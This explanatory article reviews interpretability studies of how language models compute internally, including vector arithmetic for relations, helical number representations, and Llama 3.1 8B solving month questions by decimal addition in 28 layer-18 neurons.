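A transformer could perform inside its layers an addition similar to the one people apply to word2vec vectors to solve analogies. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested this in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2024). When GPT-2 Medium answers a question about the capital of Poland, the logit lens shows "Poland" in the middle layers and "Warsaw" after a later feedforward network. The researchers took the vector this network added and inserted it into unrelated prompts, where it could turn "China" into "Beijing".

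The finding is that roughly the same vector works for different countries, as the parallel steps in word embeddings would suggest. The addition itself is expected, because every feedforward network adds a vector to the residual stream. The evidence covers relations with one answer per word, such as capitals and past tenses. The mechanism appears when the model has to recall the answer from training, but not when it can copy the answer from the prompt.

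Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models represent numbers by combining circles with a straight line. A number a has a coordinate proportional to a, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Plotting the linear coordinate against one of the circles gives a helix. In GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced a number's vector with the corresponding point on the fitted helix, which kept much of the effect of inserting the full vector. They argued that the models add with a version of the Clock, the algorithm that multiplies coordinates on a circle. The interventions support the claim that the models use the helix, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not work out exactly how the layers turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

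In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a shape through more of a model's computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to continue text with a fixed line width, predicting a line break when the next word would not fit. The model's vectors represent the number of characters since the last break as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions, and another curve represents the line width. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that positions on the two curves line up when the line is nearly full. Changing the count within its small subspace changed the predicted line breaks. The angles on the curve matter to this calculation because the heads compare positions by inner products. The result concerns one task in one model, whose weights are not public.

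### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. The model arranges the months in a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by moving half a turn around it.

The model's mistakes already suggest something like this. With offsets of up to 24 months, it answered every question correctly when the month number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was larger. On a circle, moving four months on from November is the same rotation as moving four months on from January, so a model that only rotated should not make more mistakes when the count passes December.

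Feucht and colleagues used a distributed alignment search at the last token of the prompt to locate the calculation. Just before the feedforward network of layer 18, they could swap the starting month and the offset separately, with success rates of 93% and 98%. Just after it, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, but they could swap the answer in 85% of cases. They found the same transition for weekdays, for hours on a 24-hour clock and for ordinary addition.

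They then looked for the circle. A circular probe recovered the starting month at the month's own token in many successive layers. At the last token, where the model combines the month with the offset, no clear circle for the answer appeared until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had started to produce the answer.

In the most informative experiments, the researchers copied the answer part of a vector from one kind of question into another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Across all sums, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it answered month questions correctly without intervention. For weekdays and hours, it gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

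Swapping in the other direction tests the circle directly. On a circle with a period of 12, the numbers 2 and 14 are the same point, so a model that had only rotated from August to February would have no 14 to pass on. Circles with other periods can separate the two numbers:

| Period of the circle | Angle of 2 | Angle of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60° | 60° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° |
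| 2 | 0° | 0° |

When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer part from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to produce 14. Across all month questions, it gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time and never gave the name of a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they led to different numbers.

The 60% figure includes answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't track hundreds in calendar questions, because the sums are always small. This fits the periods they found in the model's vectors (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100). All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

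The swaps also explain some wrong answers. The model fails on "twenty months after October", but copying activations from such failed questions into addition prompts produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

False features are a concern here because Sutter and colleagues found them in two-digit addition. But Feucht and colleagues trained the search on each task separately, so it could not fit the swaps between tasks. A combination of unrelated directions would be unlikely to turn month questions into the right sums.

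### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues also identified the part of the network that does the addition. They looked for neurons in the layer-18 feedforward network that write mainly into the directions holding the answer, and found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that network. They then set neurons to zero and measured the model's accuracy on ordinary addition:

| Neurons kept in the layer-18 feedforward network | Addition accuracy |
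|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| All except the 28 | 24% |
| Only the 28 | 86% |

With only the 28 neurons, the model made most of its errors when both numbers were large, so the researchers probably missed some neurons with long periods.

Each neuron belongs to a group with one period. Its activation varies with that period as the numbers change, and it writes into the plane of the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the answer, 22, is at 72° on the circle with period 10 and at 144° on the circle with period 5. Each neuron in a group contributes a vector whose length depends on how active the neuron is, and the sum of the group's vectors points approximately to the answer on its circle.

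The neurons can combine two inputs because each one multiplies two quantities:

activity = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h),

where h is the incoming vector, g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor mainly reads the starting time and the other the offset. One neuron with period 5 has a first factor that responds to hours divisible by five, such as 15:00, and a second that responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1, such as six or eleven hours. In ordinary addition, by contrast, both factors in all 28 neurons respond to both numbers.

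Short periods make the answer more precise, because neighbouring numbers are very close together on a circle with period 100. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

To test the circles themselves, the researchers trained probes for the sine and cosine of each period on ordinary addition, then used the probes' directions to change the sum in calendar questions. For example, "Four months after March" has the sum 7 and the answer July. Setting the positions on the circles to those of 6 should change the answer to June. The model's probabilities generally shifted to the intended answers. The probes were not trained on calendar questions, so an accidental match is again unlikely.

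However, this worked with an intervention that made the radius of each circle ten times its normal size. Feucht and colleagues think the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Such a large change also moves the vector far outside its usual range, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the swaps and the removal of neurons.

The account also fits weekdays less well. Swapping from weekday questions into addition gave sums consistently 4 too high if Monday counts as 1, and the steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers don't claim to know how the model numbers the days. They also didn't trace how later layers turn 14 into February. They studied only Llama 3.1 8B and only questions that count forwards.

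### How both results on months can be true

Engels and colleagues found that models' answers to calendar questions depend on the circle, while Feucht and colleagues found that the calculation doesn't rotate around it. Their experiments examined different places in the model. Engels and colleagues changed the representation of the starting day or month at its own token, before the model had combined it with the offset. Moving August to October's position would change the answer under either algorithm, because a model that rotates would start from a different angle and a model that adds would start from 10 instead of 8.

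The results conflict only over what happens later in the computation. At layer 25 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues found a circle for the answer at the last token, after subtracting the separate effects of the starting day and the offset. They suggested that the model might produce it with something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm. Feucht and colleagues found a similar late circle in Llama 3.1 8B, but it appeared after the sum, so it is probably the format the model converts its result into. Their evidence is stronger, because Engels and colleagues fitted the late circle but did not intervene on it. Nobody has repeated the full set of swaps on Mistral 7B, which could work differently.

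Llama 3.1 8B computes with periodic geometry, but the periods are those of decimal numbers, not the calendar. An observer would first pick the circle of twelve months, which co-occurrence statistics already predict. They could plot that circle, show by intervention that the model's answer depends on it, and still infer the wrong algorithm.

### Relations that are well organised but unused

Models also form orderly shapes that have little effect on the answer. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used prompts in which the model must work out the offset. In one, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and the model has to name the month that falls the same length of time after May. If January, March and May are A, B and C, the answer is C + (B − A), which is July.

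They ran the model on every combination of months and split the vector at the last token into parts. One part depends on A alone, one on B alone, one on A and B jointly, and so on. The joint part for A and B is

h_AB = (average over C) − (overall average) − (effect of A) − (effect of B).

Suppose A and B can each take two values, and a coordinate is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Knowing only A, or only B, leaves the average at ½, so neither has an effect by itself. All the variation is in the joint part, which is ½ for a match and −½ otherwise.

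In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the joint part for each pair of months depended mainly on the difference between them. This was true of B − A, C − B and A − C, although only B − A is needed. Removing the joint part for A and B around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy. Removing either of the other two had little effect, although a plot would show a similar order in all three.

Co-occurrence is again a likely explanation for the unused structure, because the joint parts were still organised by the differences in control prompts that mentioned the months without posing the task. In contrast, the part that depends on all three months together was organised by the answer only when the prompt posed the task, and the model depended on this part from about layer 18.

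Arora and colleagues also checked that the model uses the order within the joint part for A and B. Replacing the vector for one difference with the vector for a difference four months larger tended to move the answer four months later. Vectors taken from similar prompts about hours also worked in prompts about months. In the later layers, keeping only the average vector and the part for all three months even gave higher accuracy than leaving the model unchanged, so some of the other parts may interfere with the answer.

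Arora and colleagues repeated the experiments on seven models with between 3 and 24 billion parameters, while Feucht and colleagues studied only one model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the change occurs at layer 18, the same layer where the 28 neurons add. But Arora and colleagues sorted the vectors by the final month and did not look for a sum such as 14, so their results don't show whether the model also uses decimal addition when it has to infer the offset.
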